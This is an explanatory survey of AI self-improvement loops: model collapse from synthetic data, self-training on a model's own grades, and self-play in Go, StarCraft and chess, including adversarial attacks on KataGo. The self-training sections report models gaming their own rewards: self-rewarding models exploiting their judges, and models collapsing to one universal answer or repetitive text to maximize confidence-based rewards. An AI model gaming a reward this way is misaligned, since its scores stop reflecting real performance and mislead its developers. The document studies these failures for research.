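However, the strongest verifier had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so the loop had access to far more real data than the initial 500 images. With verifiers trained on less of that data, performance plateaued early or even declined. A second test, on news summaries, used a nearly ideal verifier that scored each summary by its word overlap with the human-written one. Performance improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Both experiments show that a verifier can pass human knowledge to a model, but the developer still needs a source for that knowledge.

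The amount of data per round matters too. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models that trained on a constant amount of reward-filtered data each round improved at first and then got worse. When the amount grew each round, models generally improved, and more smoothly, though they declined somewhat after very long training. The paper doesn't settle the cause. A biased reward would produce this pattern, but repeated fine-tuning might too.

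In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that error in a recursive loop grows exponentially without enough real data, which corresponds to a gain above 1. Instead of using an outside verifier, they have the model filter its output by its own confidence. This can remove mistakes only if confidence is a guide to correctness, so errors the model is confident about would pass the filter. In the regression of Yi and colleagues, a filter centred on the model's own estimate would discard outlying labels equally on both sides. It would reduce the error added each round, but the gain would stay at 1 and nothing would correct the model's existing mistakes. Self-verification is therefore better suited to preserving what a model knows than to improving it.

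### Models that learn from each other

Text on the web comes from many models, so a new model will also learn from other models' output. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) simulated this with pairs of small language models. Both models in a pair trained on the same books, but one also had private science questions and the other had private maths problems. In each generation, both models wrote text that went into a common pool for the next round of fine-tuning.

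The table gives the loss of a pair of Llama models with 1 billion weights, at the start and after 15 generations. The last three columns differ in how much of the training data came from the common pool.

| Model and task | Start | No synthetic data | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
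| Science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With half synthetic data, each model learned a good deal about the other's subject and forgot almost nothing about its own. The pool had passed on information from private datasets that the models never shared directly. With only synthetic data, the maths model lost much of its advantage in maths. The models were completing prompts from the human-written datasets, and the damage might have been greater if they had generated text without these prompts.

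The exchange also made the models more alike. Vu and colleagues measured how similar their answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. With half synthetic data, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science and from 0.88 to 0.93 on maths. Without the exchange, similarity fell on both subjects. On the books, it rose in every case, even without synthetic data, because both models kept training on the same books.

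A competitor's output can contain facts that weren't in a model's training data, so it is an anchor for that model. It doesn't anchor the two models as a pair, because they can only exchange information that they already contain. Once each has learned the other's material, the benefit ends, but the models remain similar. The experiments covered at most three models and added no new human text, so they don't show how quickly this would happen on the web.

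*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the theory to networks of models. A model collapses if and only if a chain of training data leads to it from models that have no stable source. A model can train entirely on synthetic data and remain stable if the model producing that data is stable.

### Synthetic text in real pretraining

Some developers add synthetic text on purpose, as Microsoft did when it trained its Phi models partly on machine-written "textbooks". *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested this practice in large-scale pretraining. It found that adding rephrased versions of natural documents to natural text did not degrade performance. Adding textbook-style text written from scratch often did, even alongside a large proportion of natural text, and especially when the total amount of data was small. A plausible reason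 is that a rephrased document takes its content from a human author, whereas the content of a generated textbook comes from the model that wrote it.

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues also pretrained language models with different shares of synthetic text and found that performance tended to fall as the share rose. Together, these results indicate that synthetic text is not always harmful but cannot simply replace human text. However, they cover only a single round of training, and no published experiment in this literature includes large-scale pretraining over several generations. Developers have also disclosed little about their training data since 2023.

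It is also unclear how much synthetic text enters training sets by accident. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate by Sun and colleagues that up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora is AI-generated. That is an upper figure for particular sites, and the share across the web could be much lower. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which Schaeffer and colleagues equate to a thousandth of what humanity produces. That figure is nearly three years old, and most of those words never appeared on a public page.

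If 40% of a training set were synthetic, the formula from *Strong Model Collapse* would put the error floor at 0.16c². The value of c² for web text depends heavily on selection, because people publish only some of what models write for them and developers filter it again before training. This selection probably removes many errors, but it can also remove unusual text, human-written or not, that later models need to learn about rare subjects.

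## What happens when a model trains on its own answers or grades?

In the training loops this section covers, people supply the questions and the model answers them. A grade determines how each answer affects the next version of the model. The grade can come from an answer key, the model's own judgment, or agreement among its answers.

### Answers checked against a key

*STaR* (2022) introduced a way to teach a language model step-by-step reasoning using questions with known answers but no worked solutions. Each round has four steps:

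1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes a solution to every question.
2. Where its answer is wrong, it sees the right one and writes a solution that leads to it.
3. A filter keeps only the solutions that end in the right answer.
4. The model trains on those solutions, and the next round begins.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes the last step as ordinary supervised training on the solutions that pass. The filter is a gate, which controls what self-generated material may enter the training data, and the answer key is the anchor.

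This gate checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning passes if the answer happens to be correct. On yes-or-no questions, half of all random guesses pass, and *STaR* reports that such tasks produce many poor solutions. The method also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could not begin to improve this way, even on arithmetic.

ReST-EM, the method of *Beyond Human Data* (2023), replaces the answer key with any automatic reward, such as a set of tests for a program. It significantly improved maths and coding performance with little compute compared with pretraining, and the models did not get worse at other tasks. But it still needed a set of human-written problems and care to avoid overfitting, and the model's performance remained below its pass@k.

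Pass@k matters because the gate can only select from answers the model produces. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and trains on that solution, it will probably succeed more often. A problem it never solves adds nothing, unless the model is given the answer first, as in *STaR*. Single-attempt accuracy therefore tends to approach the starting model's pass@k and then level off, except where skills learned on one problem help with another.

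In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found small gains from applying STaR to two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 44.0% for the 4-billion-weight model and from 49.3% to 50.0% for the 8-billion-weight one. Over 15 rounds, the smaller model's accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell, as it did with the other self-training methods they tested.

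### The model as its own judge

Many tasks have no answer key. Self-rewarding language models (Yuan et al., 2024) write several responses to an instruction, score them, and train to prefer the ones they scored higher. The same weights produce both the responses and the scores, so each round of training changes how the model writes and how it scores. If it favors long or confident answers when scoring, it learns to write them, and nothing outside the loop corrects the scoring.

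Chen and colleagues rank training signals by reliability, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. Across the papers they reviewed, more reliable signals went with stronger demonstrated improvement, and self-rewarding models learned to exploit their own judges. This pattern comes from separate papers, not a controlled comparison.

Self-grading works better when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player searches for a way to combine given numbers to reach a target and can check any attempt with a single calculation. The model wrote solutions and judged whether each was correct. Around training step 200, its grades became less accurate as it started to produce wrong answers that passed its own check. Their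 accuracy then recovered and stayed above one half, and the model's true success rate kept rising throughout.

An instruction-trained model with 1.7 billion weights improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts. The version without instruction training learned with only one of them. He and colleagues class this self-grading as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving. But the model still produces the grade, so the grade is only as reliable as the model's arithmetic.

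### Why agreement can reward a wrong answer

A self-consistency reward grades a model's answers without an answer key or a judge. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. This makes sense at first because right answers tend to match each other more often than wrong ones do.

Suppose the model answers a question 32 times and is rewarded for giving the most common answer. Fourteen of its answers are 7, which is wrong, ten are 12, which is right, and eight are something else. Only the 7s earn the reward, so training makes 7 more likely and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. If each round doubles the odds of the most common answer, a share of 40% becomes 57%, then 73%, then 84%, and after ten rounds it is above 99%. He et al. prove that the share approaches 100% geometrically, provided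 that the most common answer never changes and each update increases its share.

This process alone does not explain a collapse. If the model settled on its first majority answer to each question, it would end up as accurate as its initial majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single attempt. Accuracy can fall far below that because all questions share the same weights. A model that answers 7 to every question gets the maximum reward, because its answers always match the majority.

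A habit of giving the same answer regardless of the question can spread from hard questions to easy ones. On a hard question, the model's real attempts produce many different answers, and the most common might get only 10% of the votes. If the model answers 7 to any question 15% of the time, 7 wins that vote. The reward then makes the model answer 7 more often on all questions, and 7 starts to win even where the real attempts agree more.

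### How long agreement works

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in maths. At each training step, the model answered each of 16 questions 32 times. They trained it on each of three problem sets separately, then measured its single-attempt accuracy on three other maths competitions. With every training set, accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level. With two of them, 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset and 919 older competition problems, the peak matched the accuracy reached by training with the true answers.

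The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy of the run with true answers, and then fell sharply, while the run with true answers kept improving. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began roughly halfway through the first pass, before the model had seen any question twice. Memorising the training problems therefore can't have caused it. On MATH, accuracy also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes.

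The model's self-assigned reward jumped just as its accuracy collapsed. Afterwards, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Stopping early. They held out 1% of DAPO with its true answers and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. The other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small anchor was enough to find a good stopping point.
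- Freezing the labels. The original model voted on every question once, and the trained model had to match those votes. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- Using easier problems. Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse considerably, and accuracy kept improving over three passes. It reached about the level of training with true answers on the full set. Choosing the problems by how strongly the model's votes agreed, which requires no key, also worked.

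Frozen labels help because a model can no longer earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. If it always says 7, it earns a reward only on the questions where the original model voted for 7. The labels still contain the original model's mistakes, but later training cannot change the labels.

The same reward was also stable on very small datasets. When the model trained on the 30 problems of a single competition, its answers to each question became identical, but its accuracy stayed high. Once all answers to a question agree, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from comparing them. On a large dataset, new questions keep pushing the model toward agreement.

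He et al. found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 128 problems or fewer, but exploited the reward when trained on 512 or more. With 512 problems, this happened in all three repetitions.

### Label-free training in 2026

He and colleagues then compared five rewards that come entirely from the model. All of them reward some form of confidence, but they failed in three different ways:

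| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty at each token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |

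The third row follows from multiplying the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer has a total probability of about 35%, and a 100-token answer has less than 0.003%. The entropy rewards average over tokens instead, so a model can improve its score by adding predictable, repetitive text.

Researchers tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, number of answers per question and limits on how far the model could change. Nearly every setting ended in decline, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

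How soon training collapsed depended more on the model than on the settings. He et al. counted the training steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct, using settings chosen to speed up the collapse. The count ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models. The models that lasted longer also gained more from training with true answers. A short run without labels could therefore help developers choose a model, although seven models is a small sample for a general rule.

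Early gains from wrong labels are harder to explain. He et al. trained a model on only 32 problems, chosen because its majority answer to them was almost always wrong. Its accuracy on two other competitions still rose.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation based on how each training step adds up the weight changes from many questions. In a batch of 64 or more questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a question comes from that question itself, so a wrong label matters only if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong labels.

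After a correction for the choice of questions, the update from majority labels and the update from true labels had a directional similarity of 1, within the margin of error, for all five models. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.

They also corrupted the true labels in two ways. Flipping 20% of them at random left the update's direction unchanged. Flipping the same share based on answer length reduced the similarity to 0.29, and flipping about 30% this way made the update point slightly away from the right direction. Errors that follow a common rule are therefore far more harmful than random ones, and a universal answer like 7 is an error of this kind.

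This also explains how a model can learn to answer questions that its own majority vote got wrong. In a 20-step run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer changed from wrong to right on 13 of 66 difficult test problems, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems.

Training on true labels still gave better results. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-answer majority vote on a standard maths test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Errors in successive steps were also slightly correlated, so they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. The study covers too few steps to show whether this accumulation eventually causes the collapse seen after hundreds of steps.

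Some of the early improvement may have little to do with reasoning. Work cited by He and colleagues attributes it to models learning the expected answer format, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Most of these experiments use Qwen, so comparing a self-trained model with one trained on true labels is more informative than comparing it with the untrained model.

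Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen labels worked about as well as fresh ones, but Wilson and colleagues found that a frozen model's labels provided much less of the true update, even though they were almost as accurate. Freezing may make learning more stable but slower, though neither study tests this directly.

Newer methods try to detect or prevent false agreement. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Co-Rewarding compares the model's answers across reworded versions of the same question and uses a slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher. TTRL-Guard intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the votes. Both reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on what the model already tends to answer.

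### Can a correct grade prevent collapse?

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, studied a self-improvement loop with correct grades. Qwen-2.5-7B wrote programs for competitive-programming problems, and an automatic grader ran each one and returned pass or fail. In a 200-step run, pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. Lin did this long run only once.

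The run used REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms. The model writes several answers, and each one changes the weights as follows:

change in weights ∝ (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(answer)

Here π(answer) is the probability the model gives to the answer, and the gradient is the direction that increases it fastest. The baseline is often the average reward, so answers that score above average become more likely and the rest less likely. Lin did not subtract the average. With rewards of 0 and 1, training then uses the programs that pass and ignores the others, much as in *STaR*, but with new answers at every step.

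GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The advantage replaces the bracket in the REINFORCE formula. If 4 of 16 programs pass, each passing program gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one gets about −0.6. If 15 pass, the single failure gets about −3.9. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.

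Both algorithms can include a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The model then maximizes

average reward − β × (divergence from a reference model)

The reference is usually the model before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a reward of 0 or 1, the best policy under this formula multiplies the reference's odds of giving a rewarded answer by e^(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05. A penalty this size can slow the model's drift, but in theory it still lets the model become almost certain to give answers that earn the reward.

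Lin compared three successive 50-step campaigns with and without a penalty. Without one, the campaigns ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With β = 0.05, they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and with a penalty that grew from campaign to campaign, they ended at or near zero. Lin attributes the results with a penalty to its tying each campaign to the damaged model from the previous one, but this can't explain the first campaign, which started from an undamaged model and still ended near zero.

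The main experiment chained ten campaigns of 20 steps each. In the early-stopping variant, each campaign began with a rollback to the best version saved during the previous campaign. It then ran for only three steps more than the previous campaign had taken to peak, within set limits. Another variant, CARE, kept a record of earlier campaigns and used it to decide whether to repeat, shorten or reject a strategy.

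| Method, Qwen-2.5-7B | Mean final pass@1 | 95% interval | Chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

None of these averages exceeded the untrained model's score of 25%. Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two of the three chains, but the third fell from 35% to zero in its last campaign. With a smaller 3-billion-weight model, CARE did best at 9.5%, compared with 6.8% for GRPO and 4.9% for plain REINFORCE.

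GRPO preserved more progress than REINFORCE from one campaign to the next, but pass@1 fell almost as much within a campaign. From the best step to the last, it dropped by an average of 17.6 points under REINFORCE and 16.5 under GRPO. On average, 78% of the drop under REINFORCE happened in a single step, usually near the end, so a check after the campaign came too late.

These drops may be partly measurement noise. The best of 20 noisy scores will usually be higher than the last, even if the model hasn't changed. If each score varied randomly around a constant level with a standard deviation of 9 points, the average gap would be about 17 points.

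Other results also suggest large fluctuations. In the penalty experiment, models that had ended the first campaign at 7% or below started the second at 56% to 63%. Lin also restarted the long training run from step 50 and from step 150. The first restart ended at 81% and the second at zero, but their average scores over the whole restart were 27% and 24%. Models trained in five plain campaigns scored 12.3% on one held-out set of Python problems and 41.5% on another.

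Lin's results are therefore good evidence that training was unstable, but weaker evidence of how far or how suddenly the model's ability fell. Training with a correct reward doesn't always end this way. In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, the run trained with true answers was still improving after the self-graded run had collapsed. That experiment used a baseline and thousands of problems, while Lin's campaigns had 50 training problems each.

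### Rising scores and falling variety

A correct reward can still harm a model because it shows only which of the model's attempts passed, not which methods the model is losing.

Suppose a model uses method A 60% of the time and method B 20% of the time, and both work. The remaining 20% of its attempts fail. In the simplest version of REINFORCE, where each method has its own adjustable score, the average update to a method's score is

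its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

The average reward is 0.8, so A's score rises by 0.12 and B's by 0.04, while the score for failing falls by 0.16. After one update of this size, A's share is 64.1%, B's is 19.7% and failures are down to 16.2%. B's share has fallen even though B always works, because A's score rose more. The overall success rate, and therefore pass@1, has risen from 80% to 83.8%.

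The lost method may be the only one that solves certain other problems. Without a baseline, an algorithm keeps boosting whichever methods it samples, even after every attempt succeeds. Chance then decides which method takes over, much as sampling removes rare words from a generative data loop. GRPO stops updating at that point because all rewards in the group are equal. Neither algorithm can learn from a problem once all attempts fail, which makes it difficult to recover from a severe decline.

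Researchers call this narrowing a collapse of policy entropy. Lin attributes the fall in pass@1 to this collapse, but did not directly measure how varied the outputs were in these runs. Lin describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which repeated training raised pass@1 while outputs became less diverse and the model got worse at unfamiliar tasks. In experiments by He and colleagues, entropy fell faster with majority-vote rewards than with true ones.

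Entropy is nevertheless an unreliable warning of collapse. After the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, the model's text was almost random, so its token-level entropy was high, but its final answers barely varied. In the pairs of models they compared, the one with higher initial entropy also collapsed sooner. A useful measurement has to capture variety in the answers or methods, not just in the words.

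### When more training stops teaching anything

In these runs, training stopped being useful after anywhere from about 50 steps (Lin) to about 1,000 (the most stable setting of He and colleagues). Developers therefore need a signal for when to stop that does not depend on a fixed number of steps.

Wang and colleagues propose one based on how much new material each round contains. They train a small language model on the text from the previous round, then measure how well it predicts the text from the current one. The measure is the average negative log-probability per token, which is high for surprising text. They define the learnable information gain of a round as

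gain = average surprise of the new text − average surprise of the previous text

If the small model fits the previous round's text perfectly, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new text from the old plus the change in entropy. The gain is close to zero when the new text resembles the old.

They tested it for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base with a method in which the model also writes its own problems. The gain reached zero in round 3, and accuracy peaked in round 4 and was much lower by round 15. At five of these rounds, Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out maths problems:

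| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Entropy of solution methods | Different correct methods per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 1.89 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 1.91 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.17 | 1.41 |

Variety started to fall one round before accuracy did. By the end, pass@1 had fallen by a third from its peak, and the number of correct methods had nearly halved.

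However, the formula doesn't always detect a loss of variety. Suppose one round contains eight equally common solutions and the next contains only four of them, still equally common. The divergence is 1 bit and the entropy falls by 1 bit, so the gain is zero even though half the solutions have disappeared. A gain near zero can therefore mean that nothing has changed or that the output is narrowing. The formula also doesn't account for correctness, so random text would probably show a large gain.

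It still worked well as a stopping signal in these experiments. In all six methods that Wang and colleagues tracked, the gain fell below 10% of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold, which requires no answer key, gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. That was within one percentage point of the accuracy achieved by using test results to choose the best version.

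Stopping preserves what the model has learned but gives it nothing new to learn. Wang and colleagues also built a training method that combines the stopping rule with extra weight for unfamiliar samples. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6% on seven maths benchmarks. The average rose to 55.7% when they added outside problems similar to those the model had got wrong.

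## When does self-play in games improve, cycle or leave weaknesses?

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against current or earlier copies of itself. The program supplies its own opponents, but the rules of the game determine who won, so the result is correct even when both sides play badly.

Most of self-play's successes come from two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a clear target, a Nash equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a player at least the game's value (the average result under perfect play) against any opponent. Researchers measure how far a player falls short by its exploitability, which is how much more an opponent using the best counter-strategy would win than if both sides played perfectly.

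Self-play also automatically matches the opponent's strength to the learner's. A player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time at any level of skill, while a beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and learns little from the results.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, as a forerunner of modern self-play. TD-Gammon learned to predict the winner from positions in games it played against itself. In backgammon, the dice keep leading games into new positions. Go has no dice and far more possible moves, and early self-play Go programs reached only a weak amateur level.

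### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single neural network looks at the board and produces a probability p for each move and a value v, its prediction of the result. The loop has five steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations through a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation favors moves that have scored well so far, or that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. The network evaluates the position at the end.
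2. The search produces new move probabilities π, based on how many simulations passed through each move, and the program uses them to choose its move.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that p moves toward π and v moves toward z.
5. The updated network guides the search in later games.

The loss in step 4 is

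(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of squared weights)

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

The loop improves because search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, the final network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Learning to imitate the search therefore improves the network, and a better network makes the search stronger. The search still relies on the network's evaluations, so it could reinforce their mistakes, but the results of real games correct them. If the network predicts a 90% chance of winning from some kind of position and the program wins only half of those games, training lowers the estimate.

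Silver and colleagues added several safeguards. The network trained on the latest 500,000 games, which included older games as well as the newest. Random noise made the search consider unusual moves. A new version also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training data. An equally strong version would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty.

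After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games. Silver and colleagues saw none of the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. They also trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

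DeepMind then generalised the method as AlphaZero. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from the rules alone and reached superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. It had no 55% gate and always generated games with its newest network, so training could be stable without the gate.

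### Why beating the last opponent can lead in circles

A game is transitive if a player who beats B also beats everyone B beats. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that self-play produces ever stronger players if the game is approximately transitive, but can cycle if it isn't.

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a non-transitive game. If each new version of a player learns to beat only the version before it, the versions cycle through the three moves and never become harder to beat.

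Fictitious play changes the opponent. Each new version learns the best answer to the average of all earlier versions. Suppose the first version plays rock, and that later versions settle ties by choosing the move that has appeared least often. The sequence begins rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock. The totals approach one third each:

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can gain per game |
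| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.111 |
| 90 | 31 | 29 | 30 | 0.011 |
| 900 | 301 | 299 | 300 | 0.001 |

The last column scores an opponent facing a randomly chosen version, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Only the mixture of versions is hard to exploit. The 900th version always plays rock, so a player who knew this would beat it every game. A developer who keeps only the newest version therefore loses the benefit of the mixture.

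Most games involve both skill and some cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) groups strategies by level of skill and uses the size of each group to measure how much cycling there is at that level. The groups get smaller at higher levels, like the upper part of a spinning top. On this account, self-play should cycle less as players get stronger.

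### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players build armies without seeing everything the opponent does. Strategies often counter each other in cycles, so DeepMind trained a league of players for AlphaStar and regularly added frozen copies of them as permanent opponents (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

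Playing all past versions equally often avoids cycles but wastes games on opponents that the agent already beats. It can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose an agent beats 99 past players 90% of the time and always loses to the hundredth. Its average win rate is 89%, and it meets the dangerous opponent in only one game in a hundred. AlphaStar instead chose past opponents with a probability proportional to

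(1 − chance of beating that opponent)^k

where k controls how strongly the choice favors difficult opponents. With k = 2, the dangerous opponent would appear in about half the games.

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of the training setup:

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
| --- | --- | --- |
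| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favoring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that could no longer beat some of its predecessors. The half-and-half mixture kept the agent's strength and removed most of this forgetting.

The league also included agents trained to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained against the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. DeepMind (2019) compares them to a training partner who tries to expose a friend's flaws rather than beat everyone. In the simplified setup, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of how well the whole league resisted exploitation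 rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

The full league had three main agents, one for each playable race, and nine exploiters. It trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The best mixture of these players consisted mostly of recent versions, which suggests that the league was improving rather than cycling. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

Human games mattered even more than the league. Every agent started by imitating human players, and a penalty kept it from moving too far from their style. In the simplified setup, the rating was 149 with no human data and 1,540 with all of it. AlphaStar is therefore not evidence that a population of programs can replace outside data in a complex game.

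Its matches against people also didn't test how well it would resist an opponent who studied it over many games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test in the fighting game Street Fighter. Training with a league, or with a related method that keeps adding best responses to a population, generally made agents harder to exploit than training against a fixed opponent did. But a new agent trained only to beat them eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

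### Simple attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go seemed a safer case because self-play had produced programs far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained an adversary, a program that learned only from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during its search but couldn't see the weights.

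The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary.

The new adversary led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 search steps per move, enough to play well above human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million steps per move, which can take more than an hour per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

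The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. This non-transitive cycle shows that a very strong program can still lose to a very weak one. It doesn't contradict the spinning-top picture of play among strong players, because the cycle includes a very weak player.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the attack to beat several more leading Go programs.

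KataGo's self-play produced millions of correct game results without exposing the flaw, because a result can correct a misjudgment only if the misjudged position occurs in a game. Both sides share the misjudgment, so nothing steers either one toward a position that would reveal it.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against the repaired program and tested two further defenses.

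One defense alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. In each, KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attacks beat all three defenses:

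| Defense | New attack | Program's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

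The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps. But training it took less than 5% as much compute as training the defended program, and its attack was another variation on the ring. KataGo had to learn these variations almost one by one, though people find them about equally easy to answer.

With a moderate amount of search, the final KataGo beat every adversary from the earlier rounds, so the nine-round loop was not cycling. Testing it only against those adversaries would have made the problem look solved. Finding attacks was the bottleneck and took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

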